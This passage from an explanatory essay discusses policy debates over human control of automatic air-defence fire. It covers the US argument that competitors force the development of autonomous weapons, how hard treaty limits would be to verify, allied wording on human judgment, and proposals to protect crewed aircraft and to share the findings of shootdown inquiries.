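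Campaigners are mainly concerned with weapons other than air defences. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned of autonomous weapons that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build. That description fits cheap attack drones much better than a Patriot battery. Faster and cheaper attack drones would also strengthen the case for automatic defence, because more of them would arrive together. Anyone who wants people to keep control over air defence therefore has a reason to support limits on attack drones.

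The American case against a treaty rests partly on competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, records the argument that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. According to the June memorandum, AI can also make operations more precise and spare civilians. The competition argument has some force in air defence. In the earlier example of twenty subsonic missiles, dropping individual approval let the ship engage eight more. A navy that kept a strict approval rule and had no other way to speed up its decisions would lose ships to a navy that ignored the rule.

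Treaty limits on automatic firing would also be hard to verify. Approval, veto and automatic mode can be settings on the same console, so an inspector who looked at a battery in peacetime would learn little about how its crew would use it in war. A ban on a type of missile is easier to check, because inspectors can count missiles. Supporters of a treaty can answer that many existing laws of war, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, can't be verified in advance either, but still guide training and allow prosecutions. They can also argue that a national policy is easier to change than a treaty, as the 90-day order shows.

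American allies have their own wording for the role of human judgment. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three versions among Australia's partners and says they rest on the same law. Whether a policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" or a similar phrase matters less to a crew than the weapons control status and how many seconds they have to override the system.

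### The narrower dispute

Few parties to this debate oppose supervised automatic fire at missiles outright. The directive permits it, Schiff's bill would keep it, with conditions, and Anthropic says it offered to support it. The dispute is over how far the permission extends and who decides.

An obvious way to protect crewed aircraft is for governments to agree that no system will fire automatically on a track labelled as an aircraft. This would weaken defences fairly little, because aircraft at normal heights usually leave minutes for approval, and American doctrine already describes leaving most such decisions to a sector commander. The exceptions are low, fast attackers that appear late. An air force facing many of those would want to keep automatic fire, and giving it up would be a real loss.

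But the line would protect only aircraft that the computer recognises as aircraft. To protect the others, a rule would have to cover how broad the criteria for the label "missile" are, how the armed forces tested them among friendly traffic, and whether the system stops relying on a missing IFF reply when its own interrogator fails. The redacted Gettysburg report and the silence over Kuwait suggest that governments are least willing to share these details with one another. An agreement to share the findings of shootdown inquiries, even among allies, would require less of governments than a treaty on autonomy and would address mistaken shootdowns more directly.
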